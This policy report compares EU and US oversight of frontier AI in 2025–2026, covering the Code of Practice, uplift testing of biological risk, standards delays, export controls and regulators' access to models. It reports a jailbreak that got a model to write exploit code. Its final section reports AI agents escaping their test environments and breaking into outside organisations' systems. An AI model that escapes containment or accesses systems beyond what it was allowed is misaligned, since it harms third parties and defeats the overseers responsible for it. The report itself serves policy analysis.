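By August 2025, signatories of the whole Code included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. The Commission's first list of signatories included no leading Chinese developer.

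A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a provider may show compliance in other ways. Meta would have to explain its own method and convince the AI Office that it is adequate, while a signatory can point to a text the Commission has already approved. The Commission said that companies outside the Code might receive more requests for information. The Commission must also consider commitments under the Code when it sets a fine, which could help a signatory that made an honest mistake.

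Signing the Code does not guarantee that a company complies with the Act. Only a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption of compliance, and the Code is meant to fill the gap until one exists for general-purpose models. Signing also carries a risk, because a company's written promises give officials something specific to check.

### One model in two markets

A hypothetical American company has signed the Code and plans to sell a model in both the EU and the US. It trains the model, which has 250 billion parameters, on 20 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training takes 6 × (2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (2 × 10<sup>13</sup>), or 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, three times the EU threshold. No American federal law requires the company to test the model. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, starts at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so it does not apply either.

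The company wants to know whether the model could help a beginner to make a biological weapon. The steps would look like this:

| Step | What NIST advises | What the EU requires of a signatory | Can the same work serve both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Study similar models and write threat profiles | Notify the Commission of the model and write risk scenarios | Yes, except for the notification |
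| Setting limits | Decide how much risk to accept and plan safeguards | Define measurable tiers and justify them to the AI Office | Yes, if the American plan uses measurable tiers |
| First tests | Start with cheap automated tests | Run lighter tests at set points during development | Yes |
| Uplift study | Compare people with and without the model, using safe tasks | Run a rigorous, state-of-the-art evaluation; an uplift study is one accepted method | Yes, if the study meets the European rules |
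| Safeguards | Have a well-resourced team try to defeat them | Test whether they withstand attacks | Yes |
| Outside testing | Consider independent testers | Appoint independent evaluators, with two exceptions | Yes, if they meet the European criteria |
| Release | Limit or delay it if safeguards are inadequate | Release only if the risks are acceptable | Yes, but the AI Office can challenge the decision |
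| Reporting | Publish a transparency report | Send a Model Report to the AI Office | The evidence can be the same, but the documents differ |

The order of the steps matters more in Europe. The company can usually calculate from its training plan whether the model will pass the threshold, and it must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will. It then has at most four weeks to approve its Framework, including the tiers. Since training a large model often takes months, the company may have to set its limits before it has any results from the finished model. In this example, the company decides that the model reaches a dangerous tier if it raises beginners' success rate at a difficult laboratory task by 30 percentage points.

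The company then recruits 60 volunteers without laboratory experience and gives them a harmless task that needs similar skills to the dangerous one. Half may use only the internet, and the other half may also use the model. Following the Code, the company gives the second group a version of the model without the usual refusals and shows them how to use it well. Twelve of the 30 people with the model succeed, compared with six of the 30 without it. The uplift is 40% − 20% = 20 percentage points, which seems safely below the tier.

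The result is much less certain than it looks. The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 30 + 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 30) ≈ 11.5 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 43 points, so the true effect could be zero or well above the company's limit. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to about 11 to 29 points. The upper end would then be just below the limit, and a company that took its safety margin seriously might still add safeguards. NIST would want the company to take this uncertainty into account, while the Code requires it to do so and to give the AI Office enough detail to check the calculation.

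The choice of comparison group could lead to a more serious disagreement. Suppose a third group uses an open-weight model that is already available, and 35% of its members succeed. The new model then adds only five points to what people could already do. NIST's marginal approach emphasizes this smaller figure. The Code bases tiers on capabilities, so the 20-point gain over the internet would still matter. The company could reply that its model does not "significantly" lower the barriers to an attack, using the Code's term. A study with all three groups would measure both gains, but would require about 50% more volunteers and laboratory time.

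The company might also ask the NIST centre to test the model. The centre might qualify as an outside evaluator, because the developer does not pay it and the Code does not exclude government bodies. But the centre can test models in classified facilities, and signatories may redact a Model Report where national security law requires it. The AI Office could then receive a report that lacks the best evidence on biological weapons. Neither side has announced a way to handle this, so the company would be wise to hire a private evaluator as well.

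The same plan works for hacking, except that the volunteers would attack a practice network instead of doing a laboratory task, and the company would count the break-ins. Cyber uplift is usually cheaper to measure, because testers can repeat a computer task many times and don't need a safe biological substitute.

### Standards from Washington and Brussels

Guidelines and codes leave many details to the developer. Standards bodies could settle some of these for both markets. Companies in Ohio and Munich, for example, can already be certified under the same standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for how they manage AI, but the certificate does not show that a particular model is safe.

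NIST has published mappings, which it calls crosswalks, between parts of the AI RMF and matching passages in other documents, including ISO/IEC 42001 and guidance from Singapore and Japan. A company that already has an ISO certificate can use a mapping to see which of NIST's recommendations it has covered. But two passages on the same subject may require different amounts of work. NIST made its mapping to the AI Act in January 2023 from the Commission's proposal, before EU lawmakers had agreed on the rules for general-purpose models.

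The American government prefers industry to lead the writing of new standards. NIST's zero drafts, early texts that it hands over to standards bodies, follow this approach. Their first subjects included how to document models and datasets and how to test AI, which also matter under the AI Act.

In February 2026, the centre announced a programme for AI agents in NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. It has three parts: industry-led standards and American leadership in international bodies, open-source protocols that let agents work together, and research on the security and identity of agents. If an agent orders goods from a website, for example, the shop needs to reliably find out whose agent it is and what it is allowed to buy. Europeans could use such a protocol without accepting any American view of AI regulation. The centre also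 hopes the programme will cement American "dominance at the technological frontier".

A report for NIST sketches a way to evaluate whether AI standards achieve their aims, such as promoting innovation, reducing harm and increasing public trust. NIST needed such a method, which suggests that there is still little evidence of how much good these standards do.

### The European delay and the Digital Omnibus

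In Europe, the Commission decides the purpose of the standards. In May 2023, it asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write standards for the AI Act's high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or assessing loan applications. The request covered ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The organisations missed the April 2025 deadline.

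One reason was that they could not simply copy existing international standards. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage risks to its own objectives, whereas the AI Act protects the health, safety and rights of other people. A bank could meet its objectives with a lending model that treats some applicants unfairly. The joint committee of CEN and CENELEC therefore wrote a separate standard on quality management, prEN 18286, and put it out for public comment in October 2025. Experts from many countries also had to agree on technical tests for qualities such as fairness, for which there was little settled practice. In October, the two organisations also shortened their procedures to speed up the remaining work.

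Companies complained that they would have to obey the law before they knew how to show that they were doing so. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, as part of a package of changes to digital laws called the Digital Omnibus. The final amendment took effect in July 2026, as *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
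|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The argument for the delay is that, without a harmonised standard, each company would have had to interpret the law for itself, which would have been hardest for small firms. But the delay leaves people without the safeguards that the original timetable promised, including anyone rejected by hiring software in September 2026. Companies may also learn from it that they can gain time by waiting, which is unfair to those that prepared early.

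The postponement does not apply to general-purpose models, so the developer in the example gets no extra time. It does give American experts longer to propose international standards that CEN and CENELEC could adopt or adapt. But the two European organisations have already decided that at least one important international standard does not meet the law's requirements, and better coordination would not remove the difference in purpose between the standard and the law.

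### Whether companies will align the two systems by themselves

Governments may not need to agree on guidelines if a company sells the same model in the EU and the US, because the company can follow the stricter rules everywhere to avoid running two systems. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this spread of European rules through global companies the "Brussels effect". In an analysis of the Code, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the Code may indicate the norms that will shape global expectations of frontier developers.

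This argument is strongest for testing. The result of a large uplift study does not depend on where the customer lives, so a developer that has paid for one has no reason to repeat it for American customers. Many companies also had their own safety frameworks before they had to follow the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compares the Code's measures with the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The comparison is possible because the Code and the frameworks deal with the same questions, such as who decides on a release. Meta rejected the Code but still does some similar work.

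METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has also published a template for a combined system. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) describes the policy of an imaginary developer. It draws mainly on the Code, and to a lesser extent on companies' existing policies and California's SB 53. The template is good evidence that one document can meet several sets of rules, but not that real companies will adopt or follow it.

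The argument is weaker where a company can separate its markets. In 2024, for example, Meta's licence for the Llama 3.2 models that process images excluded companies and individuals based in the EU. A company could also add a safeguard for European users alone, or send the AI Office a detailed report while telling American officials and the public very little. Only its testing would then be aligned across the two markets. xAI signed only one of the Code's three chapters, which shows that companies may also choose which European rules to adopt in this way.

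Companies also adapt mostly to the European rules. Because NIST's guidelines are voluntary, a developer can meet the European rules first and then describe the same work in NIST's terms, which may be useful under state laws such as the one in Texas. It has much less reason to add anything that only NIST recommends, such as rewards for finding flaws. If the EU relaxed the Code, the American guidelines would not stop the developer from relaxing its own policy too.

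A few large developers can afford lawyers and biologists who know both systems. But the Code's chairs warned that hundreds of models could pass the EU's computing threshold within a few years, and some of their developers will be much smaller. The chairs wanted the Commission to update the threshold so that the safety rules would still apply only to the most advanced models. If the Commission does not, more companies will need a common standard that someone else has written.

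The claim fails most clearly for high-risk systems. A company that sells hiring software only in the US has no commercial reason to follow a European standard on quality management. One that sells in both markets may build a separate European version, because adapting hiring software to local law is easier than retraining a frontier model. From December 2027, its European customers will need documentation and human oversight that its American customers may never ask for.

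## American limits on foreign access to frontier models in 2026

In 2026, the US government twice limited foreign access to the most capable American models. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, which interrupted the EU's negotiations over one of them. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US had tested them, but reportedly dropped the request in October. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 by September, three months after selected partners first got it. Britain had generally seen Anthropic's models sooner than the EU, but once American officials objected, neither could secure access, despite Britain's record as a tester and the EU's legal powers.

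### Europe's requests for Mythos

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it gave the model only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in important software before attackers had similar tools. Most of these organisations were American and none was based in the EU, according to Semafor. Heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* notes that Anthropic also let UK AISI test the model.

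The Commission had met Anthropic by early May. Valdis Dombrovskis, the economy commissioner, said the talks had covered the model's risks and whether European companies, particularly banks, could join tests of their defences, Agence Europe reported. Thirty members of the European Parliament then wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, calling for ENISA to get access. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined because of short notice, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

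OpenAI was more forthcoming and gave the Commission access to a new model, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it received Mythos "if needed".

Commission officials planned to visit Anthropic in San Francisco on 28 May to ask for access to its Mythos model, according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). In June, the company offered access to ENISA, but the two sides still had to agree on "secure access", according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. One open question was how much of the EU's systems Anthropic could see when European bodies used Mythos, according to heise online, which cites the Financial Times. If an agency uses Mythos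 to search its own network for weaknesses and the model runs on Anthropic's computers, the resulting list of weaknesses passes through an American company.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of a newer model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

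The letter required the company to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign person access to it, anywhere in the world. This included foreigners in the US, because American export law can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner there as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Anthropic would therefore have needed a licence to give access to a German engineer on a temporary visa in San Francisco, even if she worked for the company.

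Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models remained available. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

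The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic objected that the technique was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that recalling models for such flaws would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

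A senior administration official said that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

The two sides had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four points: how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it makes possible, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's account is right, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. It might score higher on the third, because it mostly involved asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. An official who cared most about ease of use could therefore judge the technique more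 serious than Anthropic did.

### The legal basis of the order

Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the Commerce Department tell a company that it needs a licence because an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Officials call such a notice an "is-informed" letter. It goes to one company and can stay confidential, although Bloomberg published Lutnick's on 16 June.

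The second provision is an awkward basis for a worldwide ban because it concerns military intelligence in a limited group of countries. The order would also have stopped a hospital in Lyon from using Fable 5 to summarise research papers. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent", but accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual reason to worry about foreign military intelligence.

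Lawyers also question whether using a model over the internet is an export. A customer sends a prompt and receives an answer, but not the model's weights. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export control, which would have been less necessary if the department already had that power.

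The department could answer that access gradually gives the technology away, because a foreign laboratory can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether this argument would succeed. Engineers can similarly reconstruct a program's source code, with difficulty, from the version that a computer runs, but the regulations do not treat giving someone that version as a deemed export.

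Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, asked a court on 23 June to strike down the order. The Commerce Department withdrew the order a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide. European governments therefore cannot be sure whether American officials may lawfully cut off access to a hosted model by sending a letter.

### How the government eased the order

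Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June, he exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, "certain trusted partners" and those partners' foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), he credited Anthropic with "significant progress" in dealing with the risks. The company could then restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

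On 30 June, he ended the licence requirement for both models. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) counts 18 days from the first letter to the last. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 did not, even though foreigners no longer needed a licence to use it. Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government on access for other partners at home and abroad, so the government kept some influence after the formal controls ended.

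To get this far, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests. It had also promised American agencies, but not foreign testers, earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, technical staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for joint research.

Other developers faced similar limits. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also notes that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. That arrangement needed no export order.

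### The European reaction

The Commission agreed on 14 June that the new models raised "serious cybersecurity concerns". But Regnier, its spokesperson, said emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Reuters, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*). The next day, Virkkunen called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (Xinhua, *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut*, 2026). Both said the episode showed that Europe needed more technology of its own.

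Commission President Ursula von der Leyen made a more conciliatory appeal at the G7 meeting in Evian, France, on 17 June. She told an audience that included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the EU and the US "need to be strong partners in AI". She noted that they use each other's technology and their financial systems are connected, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*. Commission and ENISA officials were due to meet Anthropic in San Francisco the next day.

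Anthropic could no longer settle the matter alone, so the Commission also held talks with the White House. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that the British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance". The same article counts ENISA among the bodies that lost access to Mythos, but this is probably wrong, because the order interrupted a negotiation over access. On 1 July, the Commission confirmed that Anthropic's offer had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

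### What ENISA received

Regnier announced on 10 September that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. He credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic", according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). ENISA got access three months after Anthropic released the model to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

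OpenAI moved much faster, and ENISA had GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. The agency had previously received a specialised OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Newman (2026), in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*.

ENISA, which helps EU countries and institutions defend their computer systems, is testing how well Mythos 5 finds vulnerabilities, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026). A defender wants to know which holes in its own network the model can find. A regulator deciding whether a developer has properly assessed its model's dangers also wants to know whether the safeguards work and whether the developer's report is accurate.

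The public knew little about the terms of ENISA's access. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic had said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA was using, and a version with more safeguards could give much weaker results. The Commission also had not explained how it settled the earlier question of Anthropic's access to EU systems. ENISA still had no access to Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5.1.

Regnier described a negotiated arrangement and named only ENISA as having received the models. The Next Web presents ENISA's access as an early example of the AI Act being applied and cites Article 55, but that article sets duties for developers. The AI Office's power to evaluate a model comes from Article 92.

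The AI Office should still have received Model Reports on Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, because Anthropic and OpenAI signed the Code of Practice, which normally requires signatories to submit them. Officials can use these reports to examine the developers' own tests, but they need access to the models to try attacks that the developers did not think of.

### The request concerning UK AISI

UK AISI was losing access by the time ENISA started its tests. Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1 before release and offered the model only to a group of US organisations. The company said it was working with the US government to extend access to foreign partners "as quickly as possible".

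On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy within the White House. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute.

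The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). An official told Politico that the government wanted to go first "because they're American companies", and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model.

UK AISI could still test models before their release. Anthropic said that the institute and the US government had both helped to attack Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its June launch. American officials may have seen the model first, but the British testers had time to report problems before the public could use it.

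The order of testing matters because the time before a release is short. For example, a developer might finish a model on 1 September and plan to release it on 1 October. If American officials take three weeks to test it, UK AISI has nine days left. If they take the whole month, UK AISI can test the model only after its release, so a request to wait can have the same effect as a refusal.

The British government had little formal basis to complain, because developers give UK AISI access voluntarily. Henry de Zoete, its director, publicly acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

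The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its position and that developers could again share models with UK AISI before release. The Straits Times carried a Reuters story, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), that relied on the Telegraph's account. The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment. Butcher (2026) reported in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that British ministers were meanwhile preparing to call for tougher AI security and international regulation.

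The reported reversal restored OpenAI's and Anthropic's permission to share their models but did not require them to do so. The White House could also ask them to wait again.

### What the NIST centre did

Other parts of the government took the decisions:

| Date in 2026 | Step | Who took it | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence required for foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Secretary | Export Control Reform Act, section 4817(b)(1); Export Administration Regulations, section 744.22(b) |
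| 26 June | Exemption for trusted partners using Mythos 5 | Commerce Secretary | Change to the same requirement |
| 30 June | End of the requirement | Commerce Secretary | Withdrawal of the same requirement |
| Reported 24 September | Request to withhold new models from UK AISI | Office of the National Cyber Director | No order reported |
| Reported 11 October | Reversal of the request | Trump administration | No order reported |

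The Commerce Department contains both the NIST centre, then called CAISI, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that the June order rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When lawmakers asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said another part of the department, CAISI, was responsible for that assessment (S&P Global, 2026).

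This suggests that the centre supplies technical advice and the bureau turns the department's conclusions into legal requirements. It does not show that CAISI had examined the Amazon technique before Lutnick signed the letter. Kessler also said that other departments had not reviewed the letter, because the law did not require them to. Ordinary export licences involve the departments of State, Defense and Energy.

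According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the original and the improved safeguards for Fable 5, and its researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The company had an obvious interest in reporting this. If its account is accurate, either CAISI reached its view after the order or the department acted despite that view. A published assessment would have helped to settle the point and given European officials better evidence than a company's statement and an anonymous official's reply.

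The centre had less visible involvement in September. Reports attributed the request to the National Cyber Director's office and did not name the agency that would test the models first. It might have been the NIST centre, or the security agencies that Trump put in charge of the voluntary framework in Executive Order 14409. The White House was asking American companies to hold models back from UK AISI, the centre's closest foreign partner, only two months after the two institutes had published their joint test of Kimi K3.

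The June order also changed what voluntary cooperation means for developers. The centre cannot punish a company itself, but it answers to the secretary who can impose export controls overnight. Kessler told lawmakers that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. That probably makes companies more willing to hand over models, and may make them more careful when discussing weaknesses.

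Members of Congress from both parties had doubts about this approach. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to single companies were replacing public rules that applied to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies more closely before paying for more enforcement. Anthropic's view was similar to Meeks's. It accepted that the government should be able to block an unsafe release, but wanted a process set by law and based on technical facts.

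### American security and shared networks

There is a sound case for letting American defenders go first. A model that finds unknown vulnerabilities helps whoever uses it, so spreading access before anyone has repaired the flaws is dangerous. Each additional user might misuse the model or reveal what it found. American companies also produce much of the world's most widely used software. If one of them uses Mythos to fix an operating system, a bank in Madrid gets the repair in its next update without using the model.

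That benefit covers only the software both sides use. An American company will not find the flaws in a Spanish bank's own payment program or a Dutch water company's control system. The bank and the water company have to look for those flaws themselves or ask an agency such as ENISA. Such flaws can also hurt Americans, because attackers who take over the Spanish bank's systems may be able to send false payment instructions to its partners in New York. This risk is why von der Leyen's remark about connected financial systems matters in practice.

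Delay also shortens defenders' head start over attackers. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were six to seven months behind the leading closed models on hacking. ENISA waited three months for Mythos 5, so it lost almost half of that time before it could start testing. That is a long time to leave an ally's networks untested if attackers will soon be able to download a similar model.

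The European argument about connected networks supports sharing findings and repairs quickly, but it does not show that every government needs the model before release. The US could run the tests and warn European agencies about the flaws that affect them. That would require Europeans to trust American officials to look for the right problems and pass on what they found. The secrecy around the June order and the September request gave them little reason for that trust.

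The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) argues that the AI Office should be able to test models' hacking abilities itself. It says that an EU that has to ask permission to view threats to its own infrastructure is "queuing" for the technology, and that the June shutdown showed how the US could take away even that chance of access. Better testers would help the AI Office with models it can get, but would not give it a model that a US order keeps out of Europe.

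The security argument for restricting access is weaker for UK AISI than for wide release. The institute's specialised testers report weaknesses to the developer, which can make American users safer too, as their work with OpenAI had shown. The two governments could also have tested new models at the same time, as they did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024. A time-limited American review seems reasonable before dozens of foreign companies get a hacking model, but it is less clear what the US gained by making UK AISI, its most experienced partner, wait.

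### Whether legal power or technical standing won access sooner

On Anthropic's models, Britain was well ahead until September:

| Model | UK AISI | EU bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos, April 2026 | Published findings six days after the announcement | None in the first group; offer to ENISA in June |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 (same underlying model) | Tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch | ENISA testing Mythos 5 by 10 September |
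| Mythos 5.1 | No access before release | Closed to ENISA on 10 September |

UK AISI probably owed its lead to its reputation. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggested in May that Anthropic wanted only the best outside testers, with little risk of leaks or bureaucracy. He said UK AISI had "a proven track record", whereas the AI Office was "an unknown quantity", according to *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Bloomberg has described UK AISI as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, so a developer that gives it early access to a model can expect useful findings.

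The comparison somewhat understates the EU's legal powers, because the AI Office could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until 2 August. ENISA had access to Mythos 5 less than six weeks later. The threat of a formal demand may have encouraged Anthropic to finish the negotiations, but the US had also lifted its export controls in the meantime, and the Commission has not said what led to the agreement. OpenAI was subject to the same European law and gave ENISA access to its new model within about a week. The developers' attitudes and their relations with the US government seem to have mattered at least as much as the Act.

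Both routes failed when American officials blocked access. The British government had long cooperated with American testers, but it received no exemption in June. If the AI Office had demanded Fable 5 that month with its full powers, the EU would have required Anthropic to provide the model while the US prohibited it from doing so. The AI Office could have fined the company, but its strongest measure, removing the model from the EU market, would only have repeated the effect of the American order.

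The AI Office's legal power should be more useful in an ordinary dispute, when a company sells a model in Europe but does not want to show it to officials. UK AISI cannot compel a company that refuses. But the AI Act applies to models on the EU market, and Anthropic initially offered Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the US, so the AI Office may have had no legal right to examine it.

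## Responses to AI agents leaving their test environments

In summer 2026, AI agents from several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, left their test environments and entered the systems of other organisations, some of them in Europe. The European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic and reportedly plans formal investigations under the AI Act. The US government reached a voluntary agreement with developers and published guidance that the NIST centre helped to write. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days. The US guidance makes reporting voluntary but gives developers detailed advice on preventing and stopping escapes.

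### The Commission's inquiries

By mid-October, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to formally investigate both companies, starting as soon as that month. The AI Office could then use its powers to demand documents and examine models. It would probably want the test logs, the limits staff had set for the agents, and a record of when each company noticed the escapes and whom it told.

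To fine a company over a break-in, the Commission would have to find that the developer broke the rules "intentionally or negligently", under Article 101 of the AI Act. Neither company seems to have wanted its agents to attack outsiders, so a case would probably depend on whether their staff took reasonable care. The October US guidance describes careful testing, and European officials could cite it even though it is voluntary. The companies could reply that it came out months after the incidents, although much of it repeats older cybersecurity advice.

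The dates may also affect which failures can be punished. German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) places the best-known OpenAI and Anthropic incidents in July, but the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August. The underlying duties had applied for a year by then. A failure that continued into August, such as not reporting a breach, would be easier to punish than the breach itself.

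### Whether the research exemption applies

The Next Web reports that some lawyers argue the AI Act does not cover these tests. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before its developer puts it on the market. If this exclusion covers everything a company does before release, an agent running on an unreleased model could break into a hospital's network without its developer violating the Act.

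The exemption is reasonable because developers need to find out what a model can do before they sell it, and they might test less if every failed experiment could lead to a fine.

The Commission could answer that the exemption ends when a model goes on the market, so it cannot cover tests of a model already on sale. It could also point out that Article 2(8) does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", and that an agent attacking an operating company's server is acting in the real world. However, Article 3 defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. That definition fits poorly here, because the developers had planned a simulation and lost control of it.

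Article 55 may be more useful to the Commission. It requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. Lawmakers had little reason to mention development if they meant to exempt everything before release. A developer could answer that Article 55 applies only once a model is on the market, and that officials may then look back at how the company built it. The Commission's case therefore seems fairly strong for models that were on sale at the time, less certain for those released later, and weak for those a company only ever uses internally.

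Other EU laws still apply to exempt research, but they may not help much. The EU's directive on attacks against information systems concerns intentional attacks, so prosecutors would struggle to use it against a developer whose agent ignored its instructions. Victims might have more success suing for damages in a national court.

### Von der Leyen's invitation and the 21-country statement

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen also sought the developers' cooperation. On 16 September, she told the European Parliament that she would invite the main frontier labs to discuss how the EU could support "ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). She also called for countries to cooperate on testing frontier models, and was expected to invite Canada and Britain to take part. Companies may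 find it awkward to discuss their weaknesses openly with an institution that is considering investigating them.

Six days later, the Dutch government published a statement by leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the Commission. They noted that AI systems had recently escaped safety tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems. As Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports, they made requests of three groups:

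| Addressed to | Request |
|---|---|
| AI companies | Adopt transparent safety measures, including mandatory tests before release and assessment by qualified outside experts with enough access |
| Governments and regional bodies | Coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluations |
| UN member states | Build on existing mechanisms and consider a new international body |

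The new body would set standards, check whether countries and companies followed them, and call governments together when AI abilities crossed agreed thresholds. Checking compliance would be the hardest task, because inspectors would need access to unreleased models that companies and governments treat as secret.

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, headed the list of signatories, followed by the president and prime minister of Finland. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney and von der Leyen also signed, as did the prime ministers of Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore. The US, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign.

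Most leading developers are in the US and China, so without those countries the signatories can mainly set conditions for selling models in their own markets, as the EU already does through the AI Act. France's absence weakens the statement politically but does not change French companies' duties under EU law. Britain seems to prefer its own process, since Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to broker a global agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency.

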